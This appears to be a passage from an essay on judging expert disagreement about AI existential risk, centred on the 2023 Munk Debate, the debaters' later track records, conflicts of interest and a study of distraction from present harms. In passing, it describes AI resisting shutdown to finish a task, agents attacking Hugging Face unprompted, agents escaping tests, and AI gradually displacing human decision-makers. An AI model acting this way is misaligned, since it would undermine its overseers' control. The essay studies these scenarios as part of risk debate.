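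Goldman defines an expert, in the strict sense, as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. It is hard to see how anyone could be an expert on superintelligence in this sense, because no superintelligence exists to study. He also allows for a weaker kind of expert, who knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly but may have drawn the wrong conclusion. By that standard, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a good claim to expertise on loss of control, perhaps a better one than some prizewinners who came to the subject late.

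Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical about experts in general. He cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, and that they suffer from much the same biases. This can't be right for every subject, since a mechanic who repairs cars all day, and soon finds out whether each one starts, does far better than chance. Forecasters of superintelligence have had no such feedback, so Mizrahi's warning applies more strongly to them.

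### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Mitchell had disagreed with the worried scientists since before ChatGPT's release. She had already debated Russell on a similar resolution on the series' podcast, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

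All four speakers explained their positions in interviews with The Hub, recorded just before the debate. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe. He said nobody had yet invented the design for human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He said people would build it in stages, starting with systems much less intelligent than humans, which they could isolate and turn off. If they couldn't make it safe, he argued, they wouldn't build it, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

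LeCun also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He thought people had that desire because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, whereas orangutans don't want to dominate anybody. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligent machines will want to dominate. It doesn't answer Bengio's argument from instrumental goals, because a machine without that desire, like Russell's coffee robot, could still resist being switched off in order to finish its task.

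Tegmark described another route to losing control, in which every machine obeys its owner. Companies with human managers and armies with human generals lose to those that let AI decide, until people no longer make the important decisions. LeCun's comparison with jet engines doesn't cover this case, because nothing has malfunctioned. Mitchell answered that she saw no evidence AI would become autonomous enough to replace people, because they were such a large part of what it does.

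Mitchell also complained that the press exaggerated what AI could do. Reports had said that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites, and lied to the worker about why. She found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in, and that the model couldn't access the web. She accepted that people might use AI to do harm, but thought society had enough layers of protection to survive it.

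The audience voted before and after the debate. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67 per cent supported the resolution at the start and 92 per cent said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The recording shows 61 per cent in favour afterwards, which the organisers later corrected to 64 per cent. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

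Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing, which would have been the same if 20 per cent had moved one way and 17 per cent the other. It is also unclear whether opinion moved at all, because nobody has said how many people answered the email, and with 500 replies chance alone could shift the result by about four points.

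Even a reliable vote would have shown only which side the audience found more persuasive. The voters had all heard the same four people, so their votes were not independent opinions, and they didn't show what AI researchers thought. Watching how the experts argued, as Goldman advised, didn't produce agreement either. Von Wendt, who openly favoured Bengio and Tegmark, thought their opponents seemed unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety. One of his readers thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had relied on straw men.

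Von Wendt's post also shows how easily an expert's opinion can change when others repeat it. He listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. Bengio added that he had read a few papers on AI safety over about a decade but had only recently begun writing about it. He and LeCun had equal standing in machine learning, but neither had earned it by studying loss of control.

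A listener who gave all four speakers equal weight would double the odds twice, halve them twice and finish at 10 per cent again.

### The debaters' predictions since 2023

Track records can help outsiders judge between scientists with equal credentials. Goldman points out that a claim only experts can assess now can become one that outsiders can check later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone standing in the right place that day can see whether the astronomers were right. The Hub's interviews contain several claims that outsiders can now begin to check.

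LeCun bet that autoregressive language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, would disappear within five years. He said they were intrinsically unsafe and that more controllable systems able to reason and plan would replace them. The bet runs until June 2028, but in late 2026 the leading models were still autoregressive, and developers had taught them to do a good deal of reasoning and planning. The French business site Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun still didn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has left Meta and started a company to develop a different kind of AI, so he has a commercial interest in being right about language models.

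Scientists who warned about AI risk have also been wrong. Tegmark said it was nonsense to call 2023 "early days", because many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even one. More than three years later, it hasn't arrived. Mitchell was right about the GPT-4 test, but her wider reassurance that AI systems were tools with no agency looks weaker since AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Bengio gave no date, saying safety work should start immediately whether the danger was three years away or 30, so there is little to check.

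These records show how well the speakers foresaw the technology. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because non-experts can't check the claim that people will permanently lose control of AI until it has happened.

### Who gains from a warning

Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert with no stake in the answer over one who has a stake. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

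Critics also suspect that warnings about AI serve the companies that build it. Mitchell told The Hub that it was "great marketing" for companies to say their systems were powerful enough to destroy humanity. A writer for Undark asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that talking about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies less than fixing present harms. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that fear of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

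The charge of self-interest is plausible for company executives, and for Ilya Sutskever, who was at OpenAI when he gave his TED talk. It fits poorly for Hinton, who had left Google, and for Russell and Bengio, who were professors, though alarm can also help academics sell books and attract research money. LeCun worked for Meta when he told the Toronto audience that AI would be safe, and a company can profit from that belief too. *Nature*'s point about regulation is also doubtful. People who think a product might kill everyone usually want more rules for it, though companies may prefer rules about future models to rules about the ones they already sell.

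Mitchell also mentioned a bias unrelated to money. She said AI scientists want to believe that their work is changing the world, and some may come to believe their own speculations too strongly. This could affect Hinton in retirement as easily as an executive, and could also make an optimist too confident. LeCun said he had a possible design for safe AI and concluded, "So I'm not worried," but he had not built it and so couldn't know whether it would work.

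### Distraction from present harms

The *Nature* editorial also told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar concern. One said the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books made superintelligence easy to talk about but didn't make it the greatest risk.

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested whether stories about existential risk from AI make people worry less about other problems. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. A control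 group read none. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings slightly. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

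One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that experiment, and with so many tests one or two are likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. It also disappeared in the larger third experiment.

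This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about whether long-term and present risks compete for newspaper space, research grants and politicians' time, which are limited in a way that worry isn't. A minister who spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on facial recognition. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

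In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to *Nature* that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious failures could help with both biased software and agents that escape their tests. Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has an interest in the subject too, but readers can judge this argument without trusting him.

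### How sure a sceptic has to be

Price also argued that when experts disagree about a possible catastrophe, those who dismiss the risk carry the greater burden of proof, because the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He proposed commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity.

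By that standard, the tie in Toronto favours caution. A listener who begins at 10 per cent and hears only denials would need about 20 independent ones, each halving the odds, to lower their estimate of the risk to one in 10 million. LeCun and Mitchell provided at most two, and a third speaker who repeated their arguments would not count as another.

Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But these are expert estimates, which vary enormously and change with the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Caution can also do harm. Mitchell feared that talk of extinction could deprive people of some of AI's benefits, and people would die if a ban delayed a cure for a common disease by ten years. Price's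 principle strongly supports paying researchers to study the risk, which is cheap. A listener would need much better evidence before supporting Yudkowsky's plan to destroy unmonitored data centres at the risk of a war.
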